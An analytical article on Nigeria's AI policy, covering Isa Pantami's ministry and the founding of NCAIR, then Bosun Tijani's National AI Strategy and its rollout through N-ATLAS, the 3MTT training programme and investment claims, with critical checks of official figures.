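# Isa Pantami, Bosun Tijani and Nigeria's AI strategy

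## Isa Pantami and Nigeria's first AI institutions, 2019–2023

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy and its agencies are mainly responsible for federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Isa Ali Ibrahim, known as Isa Pantami, was minister from 21 August 2019 to 29 May 2023 under President Muhammadu Buhari. Bosun Tijani took over in August 2023 and began work on the National AI Strategy. While Pantami was minister, the government wrote a ten-year plan for the digital economy and opened a national AI centre in Abuja. It also drafted an AI policy but had not adopted it by the time he left.

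### The ministry, NITDA and NCAIR

The ministry sets policy on communications and digital technology and leaves much of the detailed work to its agencies. The main agency for AI is the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA). The government created NITDA in April 2001 to carry out the national information technology policy, according to Effoduh's (2021) brief for the digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*. A 2007 Act made the agency responsible for regulating the sector and writing its standards and guidelines.

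Pantami had been director-general of NITDA from 26 September 2016 until the day before he became minister. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi (hereafter Kashifu) succeeded him there in August 2019 and has run the agency under both Pantami and Tijani.

The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is one level below NITDA. It calls itself one of NITDA's "special purpose vehicles", meaning a unit that the agency set up for a particular task. Its task is to research new technologies and their practical use, while NITDA remains responsible for making rules.

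### AI in the 2019 digital economy plan

Pantami had been minister for eight weeks when, on 17 October 2019, Buhari renamed the Ministry of Communications the Federal Ministry of Communications and Digital Economy and expanded its mandate to match. On 28 November, Buhari unveiled the ministry's *National Digital Economy Policy and Strategy (2020-2030)*, or NDEPS, which aimed to make the economy less dependent on oil. In his speech, he praised NITDA's vetting of government technology projects, which he had ordered in 2018 while Pantami ran the agency, and said it had saved more than 16.8 billion naira. He mentioned AI once, when he congratulated a Nigerian AI company on winning a contest at a technology fair.

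NDEPS has eight pillars:

1. Developmental regulation
2. Digital literacy and skills
3. Solid infrastructure, chiefly broadband
4. Service infrastructure, such as online government services
5. Digital services development and promotion
6. Soft infrastructure, meaning cybersecurity and public trust
7. Digital society and emerging technologies
8. Indigenous content development and adoption

AI is listed under pillar 7 rather than having a pillar of its own. It is the fourth of thirteen areas in an "Emerging Technology programme" that begins with coding and ends with blockchain. Machine learning has a separate entry directly below AI, although it is the method behind most present-day AI. The list looks more like a collection of promising technologies than a plan for any one of them. Pillar 7 does not define AI or set a budget or target for it. The pillar's only numerical target is to halve the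 share of adults without a bank account within four years.

In the August 2024 draft of Tijani's strategy, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy wrote that NDEPS had "listed AI as one of eight strategic pillars". The text of NDEPS contradicts this, and Effoduh had correctly placed AI under pillar 7 in 2021. The mistake makes AI look like a national priority from 2019, although it was only one line in a list in NDEPS.

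Two other items in pillar 7 had more effect on what followed: an objective called "Skills-rather-than-Degrees" and a promise to promote emerging-technology centres through bodies such as NITDA. Training came first, in January 2020, when the ministry and IBM launched a website with more than 280 hours of free lessons on AI, blockchain and similar subjects. The centre followed ten months later.

### The opening of NCAIR

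Pantami opened NCAIR on Friday 13 November 2020 in the Wuye district of Abuja. According to Effoduh, the centre was a response to an order that every agency under the ministry work out practical ways to implement the digital economy agenda. The August 2024 draft instead traces it to the first version of NITDA's Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan. But the roadmap that Kashifu presented in the slides *Towards a Sustainable Digital Economy* (Abdullahi, 2023) covers 2021 to 2024, so it started after the centre had opened. Unless the draft refers to an older plan, Effoduh's account is more plausible.

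According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria gets Artificial Intelligence, Robotics Centre*, the fullest report of the day, the centre had a digital innovation laboratory, a prototyping workshop, printed circuit board equipment, a 3D printer, shared offices for start-ups and training rooms. It also housed the local office of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology entrepreneurship programme and, according to IT Edge News, NITDA's own office for innovation and entrepreneurship. These facilities suit people who build devices or start companies. The published list includes no large computers for training AI models, and in the August 2024 draft the ministry still counted the lack of computing power among the country's weaknesses.

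Pantami said that the centre would lead research and training, create "a vision for Artificial Intelligence in the country", find uses for AI and look after data. A national strategy usually covers these tasks, but Nigeria did not have one in 2020. He told NITDA to report on the centre every month until December 2021, when the centre might be certified to work independently.

Effoduh called Nigeria the first country in the region to set up a national centre of this kind. That claim is easier to confirm than the centre's output. NCAIR's description of itself lists research fields, including language processing, computer vision, drones and farming, but gives no completed projects or numbers of people trained, so it doesn't show how much or how little the centre had produced by 2023. The monthly reports that Pantami ordered would be better evidence, at least for the first year.

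### The estimate of $20 to $60 billion

The most striking number of the opening came from Kashifu, not from Pantami. PRNigeria's *NITDA Establishes National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotic NCAIR* (2020) quotes him as saying that AI could add 20 to 25% to the GDP of developed countries and 5 to 15% to that of developing ones. He took the percentages from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and applied the lower range to Nigeria:

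- 5% of $400 billion = $20 billion
- 15% of $400 billion = $60 billion

He expected this gain "in 10 years". The multiplication is correct, but the phrase could refer either to the size of the economy at the end of the decade or to the total gain over the decade. On the first reading, output in the tenth year would be $20 to $60 billion higher than it would have been without AI, which takes roughly 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. If the gain built up evenly, the extra output over all ten years would total between $110 and $330 billion. On the second reading, the ten-year total is only $20 to $60 billion, less than a fifth as much, or an average of $2 to $6 billion a year. The first reading fits McKinsey's global forecast, which the ministry restated in the August 2024 draft as 1.2% of additional growth a year and an economy about 16% larger by 2030.

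On either reading, the estimate rests on assumptions that Kashifu did not spell out. It holds GDP at about $400 billion for ten years (NDEPS gives $397 billion, from a World Bank estimate for 2017). It also ignores the exchange rate, although a weaker naira lowers GDP in dollars even if output doesn't change. Most importantly, it takes a range for developing countries in general and assumes Nigeria will fall within it. That depends on how many firms and public offices adopt AI, and broadband penetration was about 35% when NDEPS appeared.

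Kashifu warned that the effect might be gradual and slow to show. The ministry was less careful in its August 2024 draft, which kept McKinsey's upper figure for developing countries, "as much as 15 percent", but dropped the 5%. On the same page, it reported that the accountancy firm PwC expected smaller gains in developing countries because they adopt AI more slowly. The lower end of Kashifu's range therefore deserves at least as much attention as the upper. In either case, a single centre in Abuja could account for very little of the gain.

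### Pantami's views on AI

"Artificial Intelligence is the refinery of the digital economy," Pantami said at the opening. In this comparison to Nigeria's oil industry, data is presumably the crude that AI turns into something of value. He wanted Nigerians to own the technology and urged them to become producers rather than consumers.

His second theme was skill. He said the country needed a high-technology training centre because the world was moving "from mere paper qualifications to proven skills". The idea recurs in his work, including in the objective in pillar 7 and in his book *Skills Rather Than Just Degrees*.

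Pantami favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product on a limited scale while a regulator watches, often with some rules relaxed. He spoke of "testing technology in a controlled environment". His stated reason was that sandboxes would help the centre accelerate the growth of the digital economy, though they can also reveal problems before a product reaches the public. He thought existing instruments, including NITDA's data protection regulation and the broadband plan, were enough to guide the centre's activities.

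Pantami was least convincing on jobs. He rejected the idea that robots could put people out of work, citing reports that robotics had led to the employment of about 150,000 people worldwide in engineering and assembly. That figure leaves out the jobs robots replace, so it cannot show whether robots put people out of work. He also put the number of robots in the world at 12 million, which would mean one new job for every 80 robots.

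Since leaving office he has partly conceded this point. The Guardian Nigeria's *Pantami says artificial intelligence will replace unskilled workers, not humans* and Voice of Nigeria's *Nigeria’s Ex-Minister Pantami Warns of AI Job Risks* both report his remarks to a group of young communicators. He accepted that millions of people might lose their jobs in the coming years, but attributed the danger to a lack of skill rather than to AI itself. Doya's *Technology Will Not Take Over People’s Jobs* reports that he was more reassuring in Bauchi in October 2025, saying that AI would not take people's jobs and would open new ones to those with digital skills. That offers little comfort to people who lack those skills or the means to get them.

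His other recent statements are mostly about education. At Gombe State University on 10 November 2025, he asked every Nigerian university to set up an AI task force to guide its use in teaching, examinations, research and administration, according to Tech Digest's *Prof. Pantami Urges All Nigerian Universities to Form AI Task Forces* (2025). Legit.ng's *Isa Pantami Tells Universities What to Do about Students Using ChatGPT* reports that he also called for heavy investment in AI and stronger data protection in the same speech. PRNigeria's *Pantami Urges Mandatory AI Education Across Nigerian Institutions* (2025) reports that a month later he urged every educational institution to include AI in its curriculum and warned that Nigeria could otherwise fall further behind. In Rabat in October 2024, he told 180 youth leaders from 68 countries that AI could help resolve conflicts and build peace,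 according to PRNigeria's *Pantami Advocates for AI in Conflict Resolution and Peace-Building* (2024).

### The unfinished National AI Policy

A year after NCAIR opened, Nigeria still had no national policy on AI. Effoduh wrote in November 2021 that the country was "set to produce" its first one and that NITDA was leading some work through NCAIR. A separate effort, a 2021 bill to create a regulator for AI and robotics research, did not get through the legislature, according to Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*.

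Some rules already touched on AI. NITDA's 2020 guidelines on personal data for public institutions prohibited subjecting anyone to automated decision-making without either their consent or a law of the National Assembly. Effoduh thought a full policy should go further and limit, or at least require reasons for, the use of AI in policing, criminal justice, immigration and national security. The aviation ministry had already acquired two robots with AI features to screen passengers, and by September 2021 about 75 private organisations in Nigeria were using or building AI.

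Pantami formally ordered an AI policy only after nearly three years in office. *NITDA Directed to Develop National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Umar, 2022), a press release from the agency, announced his directive on 11 August 2022. The policy was meant to maximise the benefits of AI, reduce its risks and show how Nigeria could use it to develop. NITDA invited the public to comment or volunteer as experts, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a register of AI policies, recorded this as a public consultation.

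The drafting itself went quickly. Abdullahi (2023), in *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria*, the text of Kashifu's speech to the volunteers at their last meeting, has the details. NITDA received 351 applications and chose 63 people, who first met on 19 October 2022, split into seven groups and finished on 7 March 2023. Their draft covered:

- education and research
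- finance
- health
- media and telecommunications
- labour and productivity
- security
- general and special issues, including safe AI and the visibility of Nigerian culture online

Farming had no group of its own. Kashifu said the risks of bias, privacy violations and job losses made a policy necessary, so he was already more candid about jobs than his minister had been in 2020.

The next day, when Pantami had 83 days left in office, ITPulse's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence ready for transmission to Federal Executive Council* (2023) reported that, despite its headline, the draft was not yet ready. NITDA still had to prepare it for publication, write an implementation plan and consult its stakeholders before the text could go to the ministry and then to the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, for approval.

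Pantami left office on 29 May 2023 without an adopted policy, probably because work on it began too late, though this is only an inference. The volunteers had needed less than five months. Most of the delay came in the three years before he gave his order, which left the slow official steps to the government's last weeks.

Tijani started a new drafting process instead of continuing the volunteers' work. On 28 August 2023 he asked leading researchers of Nigerian descent around the world to help write a national AI strategy. Peoples Gazette's *Comms minister Tijani unveils Nigerian artificial intel policy, seeks experts worldwide* (2023) presented this as the unveiling of a policy, but the strategy had yet to be written. The ministry's list of existing laws and policies behind the August 2024 draft included the broadband plan, the data protection act and NITDA's roadmap, but not the draft by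 the 63 volunteers.

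## How the National AI Strategy was written and what it says

Tijani's ministry took just over two years to produce the National AI Strategy, from his call to researchers in August 2023 to publication in September 2025. The strategy is government policy but not law. Most of its content was already in the draft of August 2024, which describes in some detail what Nigeria should do about AI but does not explain who would do it, by when or with what money.

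### Tijani's case for AI

Tijani came to government from the technology industry, where he had co-founded Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a Lagos innovation centre that supports start-ups. According to iAfrica, he studied at Warwick Business School in England, and *Time* magazine put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

His main argument for AI is that it raises productivity, the amount a country produces with the workers and resources it has. In April 2025 he warned that AI "is going to exacerbate the gaps and differences between nations", National Economy reported. On this view, if companies elsewhere use AI to produce more, Nigerian companies become less competitive even if their own productivity hasn't fallen.

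Nigeria was 103rd of 193 countries in a 2023 index of AI readiness by the consultancy Oxford Insights. It was 61st of 62 in the Global AI Index, which compares investment, innovation and implementation. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy collected these rankings for the August 2024 draft. Tijani thought that Nigeria was "slightly behind", but the rankings suggest a wider gap.

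Jeremiah (2026), in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*, reported a fuller version of the argument from November 2026. Tijani named five things a country needs to benefit from AI: connectivity, computing power, data, skills and research, and suitable policies and institutions. He said government can invest in these, but "it is businesses that will build the growth on top". Pantami had talked more about Nigerians owning the technology.

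This division of work depends on private investors, but in 2024 the ministry described private funding for AI projects as sparse and cited a UNESCO finding that 80% of the investment in Nigeria's technology hubs came from abroad. Public money was scarce too. Nigeria spent about 0.2% of GDP on research and development, against a world average of 2.2%.

### From white paper to draft

In its 2023 white paper, the ministry announced how it would enlist leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent. It then included a national AI strategy among the aims of its ministry-wide strategic plan, dated October 2023.

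The main drafting event was a workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024, which Tijani attended. More than 120 people from Nigeria and abroad split into eight groups, covering talent, research, adoption by industry, policy, infrastructure, international collaboration, ethics, and safety and regulation. They first agreed on a vision for the country. Each group then set goals for its subject, chose initiatives to reach them and worked out what each initiative would require. Finally, the groups drew up roadmaps with timelines, performance indicators and the names of those responsible. By comparison, Pantami's 63 volunteers had spent almost five months on their policy.

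The ministry released the draft in August 2024, as the law firm Pavestones Legal confirms in *Analysis Of Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). It then took public comments and held expert reviews and online sessions until January 2025, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies.

Technology companies played a large part in the work. The September 2025 version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with a list of 151 contributors and their employers. About 50 were at universities, many of them outside Nigeria. Seven worked for Huawei, five each for Microsoft and Meta, three for Amazon and two for Google. These five companies account for 22 entries, or about one in seven. Data Science Nigeria, which trains people in AI and does research, has nine entries, two of them for its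 head. CcHUB has two entries.

The big companies had an interest in the result because they sell the cloud services, equipment and AI models that Nigeria might buy or regulate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and two United Nations bodies also gave a combined $3.5 million in 2024 to start carrying out the strategy, Techeconomy reported. The list does not show who proposed which measure. The draft's tax relief for data centres could benefit foreign suppliers, but its stated preference for Nigerian-made hardware and software could hurt them.

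Fewer places went to critics of government and business. The list includes Effoduh, who had called in 2021 for limits on the use of AI in policing and immigration, but not Paradigm Initiative, which published his brief. No trade union is listed either, although the strategy discusses large job losses.

### Three objectives and five pillars

The vision in the August 2024 draft is for Nigeria to become "a global leader" in using AI responsibly, ethically and inclusively. Three objectives follow from it: economic growth and competitiveness, social development and inclusion, and technological advancement and leadership. The practical measures are under five pillars:

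1. Infrastructure: the government would open national centres with powerful computers for researchers and companies. New AI computing clusters would take less than half their electricity from the national grid, to protect the supply to households.
2. Ecosystem, meaning the network of companies, universities and skilled people: a talent programme would offer foreign AI experts incentives to work in Nigeria, and accelerators would support promising start-ups.
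3. Adoption: demonstration projects in areas such as farming, health and finance would show what AI can do, and a national fund would pay for research.
4. Responsible and ethical development: an AI Ethics Expert Group would advise on AI, and a standard assessment would examine the ethics of projects before anyone put them to use.
5. Governance: an independent regulator would oversee a set of National AI Principles, check that organisations followed ethical standards and mediate disputes.

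The fourth pillar also covers jobs. The ministry proposed a study of which occupations AI was most likely to automate, and laws that might provide retraining, special unemployment benefits and shorter working hours. It cited a World Economic Forum forecast that the world would lose 83 million jobs over five years and gain 69 million, a comparison Pantami had not made in 2020.

The roles of the ethics group and the regulator would overlap. The group would give independent advice and oversee the ethical development of AI, while the regulator would enforce ethical standards. The draft also calls the group the "National AI Ethics Commission", so the ministry may not have decided whether it would be a panel of advisers or a permanent public body. The draft plans a set of ethical principles under its fourth pillar and a separate set of general principles under its fifth. It does not explain how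 the regulator would share the work with NITDA, which already regulates information technology. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a report for the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert, still describes the ethics group as something the government aims to set up.

### The targets for skills and unemployment

The ministry wanted at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35 to have AI-related skills, with women making up half. It expected this to lower unemployment by five percentage points. These are the most concrete promises in the draft, but they appear in a background box on young people rather than among any pillar's official outcomes, and they have no deadline of their own.

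The skills target is very large. The draft gives Nigeria's population as more than 200 million, with about 70% under 30 and 42% under 15. That leaves roughly 56 million people aged 15 to 29, and 70% of them would be 39 million, not counting anyone from 30 to 35. Tijani's training programme, 3MTT, is meant to reach three million, about 8% of that number. If only half of these young people are in the workforce, the target is still about 20 million.

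Much therefore depends on what "AI-related skills" means. Buza and Taha describe the goal in the September 2025 version as "foundational AI competencies". A short course in using a chatbot might meet that description, and millions of people could take one, but it would be much less likely to get them a job.

The unemployment target is harder to assess because the draft has no starting rate. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment at 5.3% in early 2024, using a method that counts anyone who works at least one hour a week as employed. On that measure, a cut of five points would almost eliminate unemployment. Under the bureau's older and stricter definition of employment, the rate was 33% at the end of 2020, so the same cut would be ambitious but conceivable. The ministry should have named its measure. It also assumed that training would lead to work, which depends on employers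 creating enough suitable jobs.

### How the draft treats risk

The ministry took its general approach to risk from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four functions, in which an organisation sets up rules and responsibilities ("govern"), works out where and how a system could cause harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage").

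The draft's summary of the NIST framework lists six characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including security, privacy and transparency, but leaves out safety, which is also on NIST's list of seven. The ministry also wrote that a system should have "zero negative biases", while NIST asks only that organisations manage harmful bias, a more realistic standard.

The draft's chapter "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria" does not apply the framework to any Nigerian system or institution. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a case study of Nigeria, warns that imported frameworks may fail if they are not adapted enough to poor infrastructure and fragile institutions. The draft does little to adapt the framework and mostly adds further lists of risks from PwC, KPMG and McKinsey.

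The ministry then scored 25 AI risks from 0 to 5 for probability and impact. They range from job displacement and misinformation to "goal alignment risk" (the risk that an AI system pursues goals people did not intend) and "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival). Including the last two is significant for a ministry concerned mainly with economic growth. But the draft does not define either term, explain how the ministry arrived at its scores or propose a specific response. It leaves safety to a risk management framework that the government would write later.

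A second table concerns threats to the strategy itself:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme |
| Funding shortfall | Medium | High | High |
| Lack of skilled workers | Medium | High | High |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High |
| Slow adoption by companies | Medium | Medium | Medium |

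By "ethical concerns" the ministry meant public distrust of AI over problems such as bias and violations of privacy, so the "extreme" rating refers to the danger this distrust poses to the strategy, not AI's danger to the public. The "medium" likelihood of a funding shortfall looks too low, because elsewhere in the draft the ministry listed weak research spending, heavy debt payments and a fall of more than 70% in the naira within a year.

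### Gaps in the draft

The chapter called "Implementation Plan" is a single page with four headings:

- Governance Structure and Coordination Mechanisms
- Key Milestones and Timelines
- Monitoring and Evaluation Framework
- Resource allocation and funding mechanisms

There is no text under any of them. The foreword is blank too, as is a closing section on what the ministry wanted its partners to do.

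The unfinished parts were important, even if a draft for public comment can reasonably have some. The five pillars contain 32 numbered measures, and without the missing chapter a reader can't tell which comes first, which agency is responsible or what any of them costs. The public could comment on the government's aims but not on whether the government could afford them. The gap is odd because the ministry said the workshop groups had already produced timelines, indicators and lists of responsible people. The ministry may have found these too rough to publish, or it may not yet have had the money to fund them.

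The draft is also weak on data protection. The ministry wrote that the Data Protection Act of 2023 "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts", though it listed principles in the act that matter for AI, such as collecting no more data than necessary. Buza and Taha explain that the act also gives people a right to be free of decisions made entirely by automated systems, and requires safeguards that let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The draft does not mention this right, which could apply directly to an AI system that rejects a loan or job application. The ministry also recommended research into citizens' attitudes to privacy before the government made policy on the subject, although the act was already in force.

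### The September 2025 version

The ministry published the strategy on 19 September 2025 as a "living document", meaning one it expects to revise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. The clearest change from the draft is the period, which moved from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029. The OECD's summary includes the draft's three goals, five pillars, ethics group, independent regulator, and targets for skills and unemployment.

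Other signs point to a light revision. Buza and Taha count 34 implementation strategies, two more than the numbered measures in the draft, though they may have counted differently. The draft cites 72 sources and the final version lists 73. Sources 30 to 72 still have an access date of 13 June 2024, so the ministry seems to have done little to update its evidence in 15 months when AI was changing quickly. Source 30 is on page 69 of the draft and page 71 of the final version, so the text before it grew by only about two pages, unless the ministry also tightened the layout.

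A short implementation plan could fit on two pages, but there is little evidence that the ministry wrote one. The Nigerian official who submitted the OECD entry answered "Yes" when asked whether there is a mechanism to monitor implementation, but didn't describe the mechanism and added that an evaluation has yet to take place.

*Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, November 2025) reported that a review of African AI policies had praised Nigeria for putting AI projects into practice but found that its strategy lacked dedicated funding. Okeke, writing for the technology site Techsoma, also noted that the strategy lacked detailed timelines and funding mechanisms. Similar gaps are common elsewhere in Africa. Of 20 African countries, more than half had drafted or adopted an AI strategy, but fewer than one in four had committed budgets, enforceable laws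 or monitoring systems, according to Techeconomy.

### Policy without the force of law

Officials and journalists have given the strategy several starting dates. *Two Years of Nigeria’s National AI Strategy*, an official review NCAIR published in April 2026, seems to count from the workshop of April 2024, when the strategy did not yet exist. *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025) reports that Tijani announced the strategy's launch in Lagos on 15 April 2025. He did so at the unveiling of the AI Collective, a group meant to help carry out the strategy. The ministry published the final text five months later, in September 2025, which is therefore the best date for the strategy's adoption and the one Digital Policy Alert uses.

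Tijani again confused the strategy's status in March 2026, six months after publication, when he told a conference in Lagos, "It is no longer a draft; it is a fully developed strategy." Emenike (2026) reported in *Tijani* that the National Assembly, Nigeria's parliament, would give final approval within weeks and that the strategy would provide legal backing for AI.

This is puzzling because a ministry can adopt a strategy without a vote in parliament. Pantami's AI policy, for example, would have gone to the cabinet for approval. A strategy also can't provide legal backing by itself. The most likely explanation is that the strategy was confused with the digital economy bill, which was before the National Assembly at the time. Emenike's article also calls a government language model a major highlight of the strategy, but the August 2024 draft proposes no such model, so the strategy may have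 been confused with N-ATLAS too.

The approval does not seem to have come. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, describe the strategy as non-binding and do not list it among the AI proposals before the National Assembly. There is no sign of a vote since then. Non-binding strategies are common in Africa, and Buza and Taha found that the nine countries they compared govern AI mainly through strategies and policies. The ministry can use such a document to start training courses, fund research or appoint ethics advisers, but an independent regulator with power over private companies would need an act of parliament.

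## Carrying out the strategy: language models, training and money

Since Tijani became minister, the government has released a language model, trained more than 100,000 people and attracted foreign donors. But it has reached less than 5% of its main training target, and most of the investment it counts is private money for data centres.

The fullest source is the official review of April 2026, in which NCAIR (2026) listed two years of AI activity in Nigeria. Its lead editor, Olubunmi Ajala, is Tijani's technical adviser, and its content lead, Olubayo Adekanmbi, heads Data Science Nigeria, which delivers several of the projects, so both have a stake in the results. In their forewords, Tijani and Adekanmbi both warn against crediting the strategy with everything on the list. Tijani wrote that not every activity "can or should be attributed directly to the Strategy document". The list is broad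 and includes state government chatbots, a university's AI policy and a feature film about AI.

### N-ATLAS

N-ATLAS (Nigerian Atlas for Languages & AI at Scale) is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government backed it to bring Nigerian languages into AI systems. The ministry announced it as "powered by Awarri", a Nigerian AI company. Jeremiah reported that in November 2026 Tijani said N-ATLAS could communicate in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and accented English.

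Lack of data is a major obstacle for any such model. Language models learn from very large collections of text. Many African languages have little digital material, according to *Unlocking the Potential*, a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026).

Recordings are easier to find. NCAIR counts more than 6,000 hours of Nigerian speech data. African Voices has about 2,500 hours from 2,865 speakers of four languages, and NaijaVoices has another 1,800. Two smaller collections bring the total to about 4,600 hours, and the rest of NCAIR's count presumably comes from the Nigerian part of a Google collection covering 21 languages. NCAIR does not say which of these recordings, if any, went into N-ATLAS. One of the smaller collections includes Kanuri, a north-eastern language that was not on Tijani's list.

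NCAIR describes N-ATLAS as open source and links to a copy on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A start-up could adapt it instead of building a model from scratch, as far as the licence allows. Developers sometimes call models "open source" even when their licences restrict commercial use.

The review gives no test scores or user numbers for N-ATLAS. It lists several government assistants, including Service-Wise GPT, which answers civil servants' questions about public service rules, and Ask Kaduna, which serves residents of Kaduna State. NCAIR does not connect any of them with N-ATLAS. Comparing the model with leading commercial chatbots on questions in Hausa or Igbo would give the best evidence of its value, because Nigerians have little reason to use a national model that is worse in their own languages.

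Esene (2026), in the favourable opinion piece *Nigeria's AI Moment*, reports that the ministry has launched ATLAS Umoja, a plan to develop similar systems for languages across Africa.

NCAIR also counts N-ATLAS among six "homegrown language models". At least two of the others have narrower uses. YarnGPT turns text into speech, and Wazobia NER identifies names in text.

### Three million technical talents

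3MTT began in late 2023 and is the government's largest technology training programme. Private companies and training providers teach subjects such as data science, AI, software engineering and cybersecurity. Some of the money comes from outside the government. The European Union pledged €45 million, which NCAIR presents as support for training three million young people. That would be €15 a person if it were spread over all of them. The Airtel Africa Foundation committed ₦1 billion.

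By April 2026 the programme had trained more than 135,000 people, or 4.5% of its target. At that pace, training the remaining 2.9 million would take about 50 years. NCAIR nevertheless describes 3MTT as "on course" because the programme has another 1.8 million people "in the pipeline".

Most people in the pipeline seem only to have signed up. In August 2026 George Akume, the secretary to the federal government, put registrations at 1.87 million, according to THISDAY's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026). Even if everyone who registered finished a course, the programme would still be more than a million short of its target. Akume said "more than 125,000" people had been trained, which is lower than NCAIR's figure from four months earlier. He may have used an old number, or the two offices may count differently. Either way, there is no sign of rapid growth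 over the summer.

The figures for jobs are weaker. More than 3,000 trainees have had paid internships, which the EU and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) helped to fund. NCAIR also reports that 3MTT and a partner programme "linked" 15,000 graduates to job opportunities, which does not necessarily mean they were hired. That page of the review cites a newspaper article whose link refers to the government eyeing 15,000 jobs, so the number may have started as a target.

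A better test would compare trainees' work and pay over time with those of similar applicants who did not get a place. 3MTT is well suited to such a study because it has far more registrations than places.

### The 700,000 people reached

NCAIR counts more than 700,000 people trained in AI skills, half of them through one Microsoft programme. That programme is meant to train four million Nigerians over five years.

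| Programme | People |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 350,000 |
| 3MTT | 135,000 |
| Data Science Nigeria bootcamp | 32,000 |
| DeepTech Ready, which Google's charitable arm supports | 16,500 |
| Civil servants' programme | 2,000 |

These add up to about 536,000, and the smaller courses with published numbers add only a few hundred more. That leaves more than 160,000 people without a clear source. The total may also count some people twice, because anyone could take a Microsoft course as well as 3MTT.

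The review's dashboard describes the 700,000 people as "AI-trained" in one place and "reached" in another. "Reached" is the safer description, because many 3MTT trainees studied subjects other than AI, and Microsoft had issued 43,000 AI certifications, about one for every eight people in its programme.

### Research grants

The Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme has supported 45 researchers and start-ups. NCAIR does not give the total value of the grants or list what the recipients produced, so it is hard to judge whether the grants were large enough to matter.

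More details are available about another government fund, set up with Google. It provided ₦100 million for ten start-ups, or ₦10 million each if they shared it equally. That is about $7,000 at the exchange rate implied by NCAIR's figures. Google added up to $3.5 million in credits for its cloud services, about 50 times the value of the cash. The credits are useful because computing can be a major cost for a small AI company, but they also encourage start-ups to build on Google's systems.

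NCAIR's evidence for its research output is thin. It reports more than 28 papers at "top AI conferences", including NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and AAAI, but the appendix it cites for details lists only 15. Two were at NeurIPS, three at a different conference and ten at AfricaNLP, a specialist workshop on African languages. The workshop papers don't support the claim about top conferences, though they may be more useful to Nigeria than many papers at larger conferences, since they cover subjects such as Yoruba speech and translation into Efik.

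### The AI Collective and the Scaling Hub

Foundations have paid for two of the main efforts to bring companies, researchers and officials together. One is the AI Collective, launched with $1.5 million from Luminate and also supported by the Ford Foundation. The Policy Innovation Centre coordinates it, and Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development help carry out its work.

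So far the Collective has mostly produced events and publications. It held a workshop for more than 120 journalists and lecturers, ran a health webinar for 220 people and set up a public catalogue of Nigerian AI projects. Its video course for business leaders had more than 20,000 views. Lagos Business School also designed a survey of 500 people's views on AI, broken down by gender, age, literacy and employment. The survey could help the ministry find out who is missing from its programmes, although a sample of 500 will include few people from some of those groups.

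The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub is meant to help public institutions make wide use of AI tools that have worked in small trials, beginning with health, education and farming. The Gates Foundation committed $7.5 million over three years for technical help, computing, policy support and partnerships, according to *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026). Lagos Business School runs the hub. NCAIR had already listed the fund as launched in April 2026, but Tijani inaugurated the hub on 26 June, so it has had little time to show results.

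Some evidence suggests that the right tools could help. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of Nigerian secondary schools in which six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot produced learning gains equal to roughly two years of ordinary schooling. They also cite randomised trials in Nigeria and four other African countries in which digital advice to farmers raised yields by up to 15%. The hub will find it hard to keep such gains when a tool moves from a well-supported trial to thousands of schools or farms with poor connections. The hub's $2.5 million a year is enough to help some institutions do this, but not to pay for a national service.

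### The $1.85 billion

NCAIR's largest figure is more than $1.85 billion in investment. The dashboard divides it into at least $1.6 billion for data centres and at least $270 million in venture capital, so data centres account for about 86%. Only three of them have a published price in the review:

| Item | Amount | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kasi Cloud, Lagos | $250 million | Campus launched |
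| MTN Nigeria | $235 million | First phase complete |
| Equinix, Lagos | $22 million | New facility announced in November 2025 |
| Other data centres | About $1.1 billion | No breakdown |
| Venture capital | $270 million or more | No breakdown |

The three named data centres total $507 million, less than a third of the amount for data centres. All three belong to private companies. The $1.85 billion appears as "commitments" in the text of the review but as "total AI investment" on the dashboard, a phrase that sounds more like money already spent. MTN has clearly spent some of its share, but it is unclear how much the other companies have spent.

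NCAIR gives Kasi Cloud's campus a capacity of 100 megawatts and a cost of $250 million. Microsoft and the technology company G42 have announced a campus of the same capacity in Kenya for $1 billion, according to Schindler and colleagues, so the $250 million may pay for only the first part of Kasi Cloud's campus.

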